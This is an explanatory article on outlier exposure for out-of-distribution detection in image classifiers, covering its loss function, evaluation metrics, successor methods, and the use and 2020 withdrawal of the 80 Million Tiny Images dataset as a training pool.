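# Large image collections as training outliers for outlier exposure: 80 Million Tiny Images and its replacements

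## What is outlier exposure, and what is the image pool for?

Outlier exposure trains an image classifier to give low confidence on pictures that belong to none of its classes. The classifier receives its ordinary labelled images along with pictures from a large unrelated collection, the pool. Training pushes its predictions on the pool pictures towards an even spread over all the classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and researchers still use it as a standard baseline.

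Outlier exposure addresses a problem with how classifiers handle images that fit none of their classes. CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. A network trained on it turns any image into ten probabilities that add up to one, even a photograph of a house number, which fits none of the classes. If the largest probability is low, the system around the classifier can abstain or pass the image to a person, but if it is high, the mistake goes unnoticed.

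That largest number is the *maximum softmax probability*. The network computes a raw score $z_c$ for each of its $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $f_c(x) = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The confidence is $\max_c f_c(x)$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as the simplest usable detector, which accepts inputs that score above a threshold and treats the rest as unfamiliar.

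### Why confidence does not fall by itself

Ordinary training does little to make this work. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports the average top probability that a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier gave to several kinds of image. The average was 0.949 on CIFAR-10's own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes. It was 0.825 on blurred random noise, so the classifier was more confident about noise than about either set of unfamiliar photographs.

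Part of the cause is the exponential in the softmax, which magnifies small differences between raw scores and so makes an even spread of probabilities rare. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. The larger part is that training only requires the network to separate the classes it is given. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell cats from dogs, which needs only the features that separate the two. It can confidently classify an airplane that shares one of those features as a cat, because training never penalized confidence on airplanes.

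Hein and colleagues also proved a theorem about ReLU networks, the most common kind at the time. It shows that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the predicted probability of some class toward 1. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but it suggests that rescaling the outputs after training won't fix the problem and that the fix has to be made during training.

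### Known classes, outliers and how to score a detector

The classes in the training labels are the *known classes*, and images of them are *in-distribution*. *Test outliers*, or out-of-distribution images, show other things. The experimenter holds them back from training to check whether the classifier's confidence drops on them. A *covariate shift* changes how an image looks but not its class, so a good classifier should still recognise a dog that is blurred or drawn as a cartoon.

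Outliers also differ in difficulty. *Near* outliers resemble the known classes in content and style, while *far* outliers do not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that many later papers follow, uses CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds of object) as near outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far outliers. The distinction is less clear for ImageNet, whose thousand classes cover so much that hardly anything is clearly unlike all of them. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the outlier sets by how hard they were to detect in practice.

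Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one outlier for every five familiar images, and at that ratio a detector that accepts everything is right 83% of the time. Researchers mostly report two other numbers, AUROC and FPR95, which a made-up case with twenty familiar images and twenty outliers can illustrate:

| Confidence | Familiar images | Test outliers |
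|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 12 |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random outlier as more unfamiliar than a random familiar image. The familiar image has the higher confidence in 362 of the 400 possible pairs in the table, so the AUROC is 90.5%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

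*FPR95* is the false positive rate at one strict threshold, where the true positive rate is 95%. In most later papers, this is the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Here it is 0.70, which accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar images. It also accepts eight of the twenty outliers, so the FPR95 is 40%. A lower value is better.

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues defined FPR95 the other way round. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the *outliers* and measured the share of familiar images wrongly rejected. In the table, catching nineteen outliers means rejecting every image that scores 0.80 or below. That also rejects four familiar images, so the FPR95 is 20%, half the earlier figure for the same detector and images. The switch doesn't change AUROC. Written definitions still differ. Zhang and colleagues describe outliers as the positive class, as in 2018, while *AOE* (Wan, Jiang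 and colleagues, 2026) follows the same benchmark but defines FPR95 with familiar images as positive.

Under the later definition, Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 of 78% on house numbers and 72% on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a larger dataset, and still found an average FPR95 above 60% for confidence-type scores.

### The loss, and one training step

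Outlier exposure adds one term to the usual training objective. For a classifier $f$ with $K$ known classes, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{known}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{pool}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log f_c(x')\Big].$$

The left term is ordinary cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the correct label $y$ of a known image $x$. The right term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution, $1/K$ for every class, and the prediction for a pool image $x'$, which needs no label. This term reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when all the probabilities are equal, and it grows quickly as any class's probability approaches zero. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the pool images count relative to the known images.

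Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and truck. Each training step draws a batch of known images and a batch of pool images, but this example uses one of each. The known image shows a cat, and the network gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so the loss is $-\ln 0.70 \approx 0.36$. The pool image shows a teapot, and the network gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, confidently classifying it as a cat. The loss for the teapot is the average of $-\ln 0.90$, $-\ln 0.08$ and $-\ln 0.02$, about 2.18, whereas equal probabilities would give a loss of 1.10. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the total loss is $0.36 + 0.5 \times 2.18 \approx 1.45$.

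The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the raw scores is the prediction minus the target. For the cat image, the gradient is $-0.30$, $0.20$ and $0.10$. Training moves against the gradient, so the cat score should rise and the others fall. For the teapot, the gradient after the factor of 0.5 is about $0.28$, $-0.13$ and $-0.16$, so the cat score should fall and the others rise. Both corrections act on the same weights in a single update. If the cat and teapot activate the same internal feature, such as a smooth curved outline, the corrections oppose each other on that feature, and over many steps the network has to rely on something the cats have and the teapots lack.

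Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on the known classes for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the known training images), then fine-tuned a copy with the extra term for ten more at a low learning rate. For images they set $\lambda$ to 0.5, low enough that classification accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered their version of FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5%. Training with the pool from the start lowered it further, to 6.2%, but they preferred fine-tuning because it takes less time and sometimes less memory. Wan and colleagues instead train all their models for 100 epochs.

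The pool is used only during training, so the classifier has the same outputs as before and takes no longer to run. An alternative is to add a "none of these" output, or reject class, and train it on the pool. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two designs on plant disease images. Adding a sixth output to a five-class model disrupted the features it had already learned, so the model had to be retrained from general-purpose weights, whereas outlier exposure could fine-tune the existing model. Hendrycks and colleagues had also found detectors with a reject class less competitive.

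Wan and colleagues criticise the uniform target because it trains the network to give the same prediction for every pool image, so a school bus should score no higher as a truck than as a cat. They replace it with a softened copy of the network's own prediction, which keeps some of the resemblance between bus and truck. With the same pool, this lowers the FPR95 for far outliers on CIFAR-100 from 54.8% to 46.1%. Li and colleagues object that training a network to be unsure about a wide range of pictures also makes it unsure about odd-looking pictures of things it should recognise. In their experiment, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure lost more than 10% of its accuracy on known classes under covariate shift.

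### The pool is not the test

The word "outlier" can refer to images used for training or images used for testing, and researchers do not always distinguish the two. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the *training images* are 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. The network also trains on the *pool*, which consists of photographs from 597 ImageNet categories. The *test outliers* are the near and far sets already described, and they should be used only to measure the result. Zhang and colleagues also keep 1,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures from twenty categories as validation outliers, for choosing settings such as $\lambda$. Tuning on the test outliers instead would leak information about them into the detector, a practice Zhang and colleagues found to be common in earlier work.

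The pool and the test outliers are meant to be disjoint because the experiment simulates a situation in which nobody knows what outliers will appear. If a classifier is trained to give low confidence on ten thousand images of teapots and then tested on teapots, it is doing ordinary supervised classification with "teapot" as an unnamed extra class. A high score on that test would be little evidence of how it responds to outliers it wasn't trained on, such as fire hydrants.

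It is less clear how strictly the pool must be separated from the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues drew their pool for CIFAR from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small pictures from the web, and removed the images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. This guards against repeated pictures, but other photographs of the same kinds of object can remain. Zhang and colleagues also require that the pool and the test outliers share no categories. The first version of their own benchmark did not meet this requirement, and they write that the overlap had "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". The pool should also exclude the known classes, since otherwise the model is trained to label some cats "cat" and to spread its prediction evenly across all classes for others. Zhang and colleagues dropped 203 ImageNet categories related to CIFAR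 for that reason.

### What the method leaves open

The loss does not determine which pictures go into the pool. In principle, the pool can contain anything outside the known classes, even noise. Hein and colleagues used noise with a very similar loss, shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. The FPR95 dropped from 78% to 15% on house numbers but went from 71.5% to 72.0% on CIFAR-100, so the noise did not help with near outliers.

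Real photographs can have the opposite bias. With the 597-category ImageNet pool, Wan and colleagues found that outlier exposure cut the FPR95 of a CIFAR-100 classifier from 54.8% to 30.7% on near outliers, but only from 58.7% to 54.8% on far ones. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in AUROC and attributed it to the similarity between this pool and Tiny ImageNet, one of the near test sets. If they are right, part of the gain comes from the pool's resemblance to the test set, even though the two share no categories.

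*BootOOD* (2025), which uses no real outliers, questions whether an outside image collection can be broad enough or match the domain of the known images. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that when the pool comes from a different dataset, the detector tends to learn differences between the datasets, such as style, instead of differences in content. A published score for outlier exposure therefore reflects both the loss and the particular pool used, and it is not yet clear how much of the score is due to the pool.

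## Why did 80 Million Tiny Images become the standard pool?

Until about 2021, researchers who applied outlier exposure to CIFAR classifiers usually took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it in 2018. It was convenient because its images were already the same size as CIFAR's, they covered almost anything a noun can name, and the CIFAR datasets were themselves drawn from it. Later researchers kept using it, which let them compare their scores with earlier ones.

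### Building the dataset

In *80 million tiny images* (2008), Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked how many pictures a computer would need before very simple methods could recognise objects and scenes. They used nearest-neighbour search, which recognises a picture by finding the most similar ones in a huge collection and copying their labels. The largest collection then available for object recognition had only 256 classes, so they gathered their own.

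Torralba and colleagues started from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and took its roughly 75,000 non-abstract nouns. Over eight months, a program sent each noun to seven image search engines, including Google, Flickr and Altavista, and downloaded 97,245,098 pictures. They then removed single-colour pictures and duplicates within each noun's results. That left 79,302,017 pictures for 75,062 nouns, with an average of 1,056 per noun and a maximum of 3,000.

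Storing so many pictures at full size was impractical, so the program shrank each one to 32 by 32 pixels as it arrived. Torralba and colleagues had found that people could sort colour photographs of that size into 15 kinds of scene with more than 80% accuracy, only about 7% below their result at full resolution. The whole dataset took up 760 gigabytes and fitted on a single hard disk.

Each picture's only label was the search word that had found it, and these labels were often inaccurate. In a hand-checked sample of 3,526 pictures, accuracy dropped after the hundredth search result and then levelled off at around 44%. Labels were more accurate for specific words than for general ones. These errors hardly matter for outlier exposure, which ignores the labels of pool pictures, though they are a serious defect in a dataset for training classifiers.

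The method does need variety, and the noun list supplied it. The list included streets, beaches and mountains as well as objects, and even US presidents and astronomical bodies. The collection is still not a fair sample of all possible photographs because, as Torralba and colleagues note, objects in web pictures tend to be centred and fairly large.

### CIFAR and the pool have the same origin

CIFAR was also created because the labels were unreliable. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes paying students to clean up part of the collection. Each student took one class, such as ship, and went through all the pictures found with that word and with narrower terms such as "cargo ship" and "frigate". The students rejected drawings, pictures with more than one prominent example of the object, and pictures for which the object was not an obvious answer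 to the question "What is shown here?" Krizhevsky checked every label and removed near-duplicates.

The results were CIFAR-10, with 6,000 pictures in each of ten classes, and CIFAR-100, with 600 pictures in each of 100 classes. On the official download page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky describes both as labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images and provides a file that matches CIFAR-100 pictures to their positions in the larger dataset.

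A CIFAR photograph and a pool picture therefore came through the same search engines and the same shrinking program, and have the same size. A network cannot separate them by resizing method, so it is more likely to rely on their content. Similarity also helped in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments with text classifiers, where detection improved significantly when they processed the pool text to look more like the known text. They suggest that without this step, the network may use easy cues to an input's source and achieve a low loss without learning much about outliers.

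A drawback of the shared origin is that images of known classes can remain in the pool after the CIFAR images are removed. For example, a photograph of two horses, which a student would have rejected for CIFAR-10, would still be in the larger collection.

Researchers had combined CIFAR with the rest of the collection long before 2018. Krizhevsky pretrained a network on about two million unlabelled tiny images, and the features it learned made a CIFAR-10 classifier considerably more accurate. In his report, he also noted that CIFAR-100 shares no classes with CIFAR-10 and could supply "negative examples" for it. Outlier detection researchers now use CIFAR-100 in much the same way, as a set of near outliers.

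### The 2018 experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on five image classifiers. Three of them classified 32-by-32 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. The outlier pool for these three was 80 Million Tiny Images without the pictures that appear in CIFAR.

The other two classifiers, one trained on Tiny ImageNet and the other on Places365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene, needed sharper images. Their pool was ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, with the images of ImageNet-1K, the widely used 1,000-class version, removed. This excluded the images of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, which belong to ImageNet-1K, and those of the other 800 classes, which served as one of the sets of test outliers for Tiny ImageNet.

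The table gives the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability before and after fine-tuning with the pool.

| Known classes | Pool | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |

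Each figure is an average over ten runs and eight or nine sets of test outliers, and results differ widely between sets. Three of the eight sets used for the CIFAR classifiers are artificial (two kinds of random noise and a set of computer-drawn blobs). On these three, the CIFAR-100 classifier's mean AUROC rose from 73.1% to 95.3%, compared with a rise from 73.1% to 83.5% on the five sets of real photographs. More than half of the total gain on CIFAR-100 thus came from the artificial sets.

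Detection improved least for near outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3%, but with the two datasets swapped, it rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. The Places365 classifier's AUROC on 69 kinds of scene missing from its training set rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%.

Tiny ImageNet was an exception, as its AUROC on the 800 other ImageNet classes rose from 72.8% to 97.9%. One possible reason is that Tiny ImageNet's makers cropped its pictures around the object, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues could do this for only some of the test outliers. If the pool pictures were also less tightly cropped, the network could have learned to recognise the framing.

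The house-number classifier's results show that a pool does not need to resemble the test outliers. Training it with a pool of ordinary web pictures raised its AUROC from 96.4% to 99.8% on icons and emojis, and from 97.9% to nearly 100% on photographed letters.

The pool also helped detectors that don't rely on softmax confidence. After training on CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is, tended to assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC was 15.8%, far worse than guessing, and fine-tuning with the pool raised it to 75.8%. A detector with a separate output for confidence also improved, from 86.9% to 93.7% on average for CIFAR-10.

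### How large and how varied must a pool be?

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried outliers that were easier to obtain than a large collection of photographs, such as the known images with noise added. The network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outlier.

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce artificial images, did slightly better. Here it produced images close to the boundary between the classifier's known classes. Training with these images raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.2% to 69.3% on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning the same networks on real pool pictures then raised the averages to 97.2% and 77.9%. The GAN's inventors had tuned a new network for each set of test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used one network with default settings for every set, which is a harder test but closer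 to real use.

Variety mattered as well as realism. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved with CIFAR-10 as its pool, although CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 real training photographs. With the datasets reversed, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes as its pool. Its AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection quality) was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and further classes added almost nothing. The main CIFAR-10 experiment, which used 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool, reached 90.5%.

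The number of images in the pool mattered little. The outlier exposure experiments often used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images because fine-tuning was so short. Each step used 128 known images and 256 pool images, so one pass through CIFAR's 50,000 training images took about 391 steps. Ten passes drew about a million pool images, or 1.3% of the collection. When Hendrycks and colleagues limited the pool to 50,000 images, so that each would come up about twenty times, detection became only negligibly worse.

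That result made it reasonable to use a small subset in place of the full dataset later. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer such a subset of 300,000 images on their code page, *Outlier Exposure*.

Even smaller pools can work on a related task. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) treated one CIFAR-10 class at a time as normal and the other nine as anomalies. They trained an ordinary two-way classifier to separate the normal class from 80 Million Tiny Images, again with the CIFAR pictures removed. Its mean AUROC was 96.1%, compared with 90.1% for the best method that used no outliers. With only 128 pictures from the pool, it was still competitive with methods without outliers. On a similar ImageNet test, 64 pictures were enough to beat the earlier methods.

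Ruff and colleagues suggest that natural photographs are so informative because they contain patterns at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout. To test this, they blurred the 64 ImageNet outliers, which removes fine detail first. Performance fell quickly even with slight blurring, and the decline was similar on CIFAR-10.

These numbers do not apply directly to outlier exposure, because the network here only had to recognise one class rather than distinguish between ten or a hundred. The CIFAR-10 test was also favourable, because the anomalies came from the same web collection as the pool.

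### Later methods kept the pool

The first successors changed the loss and left most of the rest alone. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept the pool, the type of network, the evaluation measures and the average over eight sets of test outliers. To the usual cross-entropy on known images they added two terms:

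$$\lambda_1\Big(A-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{known}}\big[\max_c f_c(x)\big]\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_{x'\in \text{pool}}\;\sum_{c=1}^{K}\Big|\frac{1}{K}-f_c(x')\Big|.$$

$A$ is the network's accuracy on its training images. The left term pulls the network's average confidence on known images towards that accuracy, so a network that is right 95% of the time should be about 95% confident. The right term replaces the cross-entropy of outlier exposure with the distance between each predicted probability and $1/K$.

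With this loss, AUROC rose from 97.8% to 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.9% to 91.8% on CIFAR-100. The lower figures are the outlier exposure results published by Hendrycks and colleagues, which are comparable only because both methods used the same pool and tests. However, Papadopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned for longer, with 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100 instead of ten. Their method also lowered accuracy on the known classes, from 75.7% to 73.1% for CIFAR-100.

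Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the confidence score itself. Their energy score combines the network's raw class scores $z_k$ directly:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}.$$

Suppose one image gets raw scores of 10, 2 and 2 for cat, dog and truck, and another gets 5, −3 and −3. Softmax gives both images the same confidence, over 99.9%, because the gaps between the scores are the same. Their energies are about −10 and −5, and the second image counts as more unfamiliar because its energy is higher. During fine-tuning, the loss penalises known images whose energy is above one limit and pool images whose energy is below another.

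Liu and colleagues reused the pool from outlier exposure, with CIFAR images removed, and its training settings. They changed the test outliers to six sets of textures, house numbers and scenes, and used the later definition of FPR95. On CIFAR-10, switching from softmax confidence to energy without the pool lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. With the pool, outlier exposure reached 8.5% and energy training 3.3%. The pool therefore made a larger difference than the choice of score.

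None of the six sets contains near outliers, so the result may not extend to them. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), discussed below, compares a released energy model with outlier exposure. The two performed similarly overall, but energy did worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whichever of the two was the in-distribution set.

*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) also used 80 Million Tiny Images by default and called this "a common setting in prior works". It contributed a method for choosing pictures from the pool instead of drawing them at random. Hendrycks and colleagues had briefly tried giving difficult outliers more weight, which helped with the hardest test outliers but made noise slightly harder to detect.

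Chen and colleagues gave the classifier an extra class for outliers. Before each epoch, they drew 400,000 pictures from the pool and ranked them by the probability that the current network gave to this class, lowest first. For CIFAR-10 they skipped the first 50,000 and trained on the next 100,000. For CIFAR-100 they skipped 200,000. They chose these numbers using validation images, but a plausible reason to skip the top-ranked pictures is that, in a pool so closely related to CIFAR, they may really show known classes. Because the procedure discards three quarters of the pictures it draws, it also uses a big pool in a way that brief fine-tuning does not.

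ATOM adds a defence against attackers who slightly alter an outlier's pixels so that the detector accepts it. It alters half of the outliers in each training batch in this way. NTOM is the same method without the altered pictures. On unaltered outliers, ATOM had an FPR95 of 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and 32.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.7% and 49.2% for outlier exposure. Under attack on CIFAR-10, the detector trained with outlier exposure accepted 99.9% of outliers, while the one trained with ATOM accepted 20.6%.

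Certified detectors aim for a mathematical guarantee that no small alteration can make an outlier look like in-distribution data. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) introduces one, ProoD, and compares it with an earlier one, GOOD. The paper also re-tests the released ATOM models and concludes that their original robustness figures were gross overestimates.

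The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it before ProoD was published, and ProoD's main CIFAR experiments use another pool. But all prior work had used 80 Million Tiny Images, according to the paper, so an appendix repeats the experiments with that dataset to allow a comparison.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also uses 80 Million Tiny Images, to allow comparison with the original versions of outlier exposure, energy training, NTOM and ATOM. Earlier published results were not fully comparable, even though they used the same pool. Outlier exposure's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is 9.5% in the 2018 experiments, 8.5% in those of Liu and colleagues and 3.7% in those of Chen and colleagues. These experiments used different networks, test outliers or definitions of the measure. When *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares the methods on this pool, the energy-based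 detector performs about as well as the others.

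## Why was the dataset withdrawn, and did researchers stop using it?

At the end of June 2020, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman took 80 Million Tiny Images offline and asked everyone who had downloaded it to delete their copies. Two outside researchers had found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. Some researchers using outlier exposure then switched to a filtered subset of 300,000 of its images, while others kept training on the full dataset.

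### What the audit found

The slurs came from WordNet, which records offensive words as any large dictionary does. Images that search engines returned for a slur went into the dataset with that slur as their label. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) counts the pictures in several of these classes and reproduces examples from one named after a racial slur. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures carried that label, almost twice the average for a noun. Other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

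Prabhu and Birhane also objected that the people in the pictures had never agreed to be included. Torralba and colleagues had written in 2008 that 23% of their pictures contained people, which comes to about 18 million. The audit's table of large image collections lists no consensual images in Tiny Images. The lack of consent and the offensive labels make each other worse. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, point out that a label like "rape suspect" on a photograph of a real person is potentially defamatory.

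Most of the audit is about ImageNet, and some later accounts confuse the two datasets. VentureBeat and *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) both report that Tiny Images contained photographs taken up women's skirts, but Prabhu and Birhane describe those photographs as part of ImageNet. They found them by using an automatic nudity detector to narrow ImageNet down to about 7,000 pictures, which five volunteers then sorted by hand, agreeing completely on 61. The audit describes no such search of Tiny Images, so it doesn't show how many offensive pictures that dataset held under ordinary nouns.

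In their audit, Prabhu and Birhane recommended removing the offensive nouns from Tiny Images, but they did not ask for the whole dataset to be withdrawn. They were following the example of ImageNet's makers, who had judged 1,593 of their 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive and planned to remove them.

### Why the creators did not clean it

After the news site The Register alerted MIT to the audit, the dataset's creators published a statement, which The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reprints. They apologised and blamed the offensive categories and pictures on an automated procedure that relied on WordNet's nouns. They said the dataset would not go back online and asked researchers to stop using it and delete existing copies. According to Luccioni and colleagues, the creators also wrote that such content threatened to alienate "an important part of our community".

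The statement gives two reasons for not cleaning the dataset, the number of pictures and their small size. Viewing one picture per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 2,750 days, or eleven working years, to see them all. But the creators' main point was that inspection, "even if feasible, will not guarantee that offensive images can be completely removed", because people have trouble recognising what a 32-by-32-pixel picture shows. Their own 2008 tests partly support this, since people got almost a fifth of the scenes wrong at that size.

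Deleting the slurs would have been much easier, since it only takes a list of words, but the labels were so unreliable that an offensive picture could easily be stored under a harmless word. The creators gave up on the dataset because of its pictures, although the audit's evidence about Tiny Images was mostly about labels. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* draws the broader lesson that even a few bad pictures can cancel out the advantage of a large collection.

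ImageNet's makers chose to repair their dataset. In 2019 they removed more than 600,000 images in potentially offensive categories, and in 2021 they blurred the faces of people who appear only incidentally, according to Luccioni and colleagues. Both steps are more practical with larger images.

The harm from the labels also depends on how a researcher uses the dataset. The Next Web wrote that any model using it was learning racism and sexism, which is a reasonable worry about models trained to predict the labels. Outlier exposure doesn't use the labels, so the remaining objections to it concern the pictures themselves, the people in them and the creators' request.

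Luccioni and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 remained in use although their images come from the withdrawn collection, and they criticise the field for not re-examining related datasets. There is a stronger case for keeping CIFAR, because students checked its images by hand. But they were checking whether each image showed the right object, and nobody asked the people in CIFAR-100's classes of babies, men and women for consent. A researcher who avoided everything taken from Tiny Images would have to give up CIFAR, which supplies the known classes, as well as the outlier pool.

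### The 300,000-picture subset

Hendrycks and colleagues offer their subset, 300K Random Images, to people who do not want to use the full dataset. They call it "debiased" and say they removed images that belong to CIFAR, Places or LSUN classes, as well as images with "divisive metadata".

The CIFAR filter is much broader than the one from 2018, which removed only the pictures that are in CIFAR. The software library pytorch-ood includes a version of the older filter in *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages*. The program reads a list of the positions that CIFAR's pictures occupy in the large dataset, and when training would load one of them, it picks another position at random. The two CIFAR datasets contain 120,000 pictures between them, so this excludes at most 0.15% of the collection. Every other photograph of a horse or a ship stays in the pool, which removing whole classes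 should prevent.

The filter for Places and LSUN instead removes training images that resemble test outliers. Both datasets consist of scenes, such as bedrooms and churches, and researchers often use them as test outliers. The 2018 pool contained many similar scenes. With these removed, a classifier's low confidence on a bedroom is better evidence that it can handle kinds of images that were not in its training data.

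The third filter addresses the kind of problem the audit found. "Metadata" most likely means the noun used to find the picture, so "divisive metadata" would mean slurs and similar words. The table shows how the old and new filters should treat some typical pictures.

| Picture | Pool used in 2018 | 300K Random Images |
|---|---|---|
| A horse that is in CIFAR-10 | removed | removed |
| Two horses, not in CIFAR-10 | kept | removed |
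| A bedroom | kept | removed |
| A person, found by searching for a slur | kept | removed |
| An offensive picture, found by searching for an ordinary noun | kept | unclear |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the filters in a single sentence and do not explain how they applied them. They may have used the noun labels, a classifier's predictions or visual inspection. If they relied on the nouns, the poor labels that worried the creators would make all three filters less reliable, and a picture of a horse labeled "meadow" would get through. It is also unclear whether "CIFAR classes" includes narrower terms, such as "frigate" for ship, and whether it means the classes of both datasets. If the filter covers both, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the subset has not seen during training the CIFAR-100 classes later used as near outliers to test it. They also do not list the divisive words or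 report how many pictures each filter removed.

Users cannot easily check whether the filter worked. The subset is a single file of pixels, and the loading code in pytorch-ood gives every picture the same dummy label, −1, so nobody can look up which noun a picture came from. Training does not need the nouns, and leaving them out means the slurs are no longer attached to any picture.

The subset contains about 0.4% of the original images, or an average of four per noun if the selection was even. At one byte per colour value, it takes up a little under a gigabyte, compared with 760 gigabytes for the full dataset. The 2018 experiments with smaller pools had shown that outlier exposure loses little from such a reduction, so many people would probably have preferred the smaller file even without the ethical problem.

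### Who stopped using the full dataset?

After the withdrawal, some researchers used the subset instead, including Katz-Samuels and colleagues in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022). *AUTO* (2023), which adapts a detector while it is in use, still used the full dataset. The 2021 work on certified detectors and *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, both described above, also used it, for comparison with earlier methods.

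Researchers can also use a dataset indirectly, through models already trained on it, such as the released ATOM models. Deleting the images does not affect these models. In a facial recognition case described by Luccioni and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission required a company to delete both its users' photographs and the models it had built from them. The creators of Tiny Images asked people only to delete their copies of the dataset.

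These examples show that use continued but not how common it was. Luccioni and colleagues say that Tiny Images was still widely circulated, used and cited, but they give no count. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, counted uses of two other withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M (faces of supposed celebrities) and DukeMTMC (people filmed by several cameras), which their makers took down in April 2019. They analysed nearly 1,000 papers citing these two datasets and a third collection of pictures of people. In a 20% sample of the citing papers, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, and 73 of DukeMTMC. Scaled up, that is roughly 270 and 365 uses in 2020. They regard their figures as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative.

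They think a withdrawal can work either by making the data unavailable or by persuading people not to use it. The withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M did neither. Copies were on file-sharing sites, and Microsoft said only that the research challenge was over. Of the six datasets that Luccioni and colleagues compared, Tiny Images was the only one whose creators publicly asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Some researchers still trained on the full dataset, which suggests that a clear request isn't enough when the data remain easy to get and older results depend on them. The request may still have helped, since without it researchers would have had less reason to adopt the subset.

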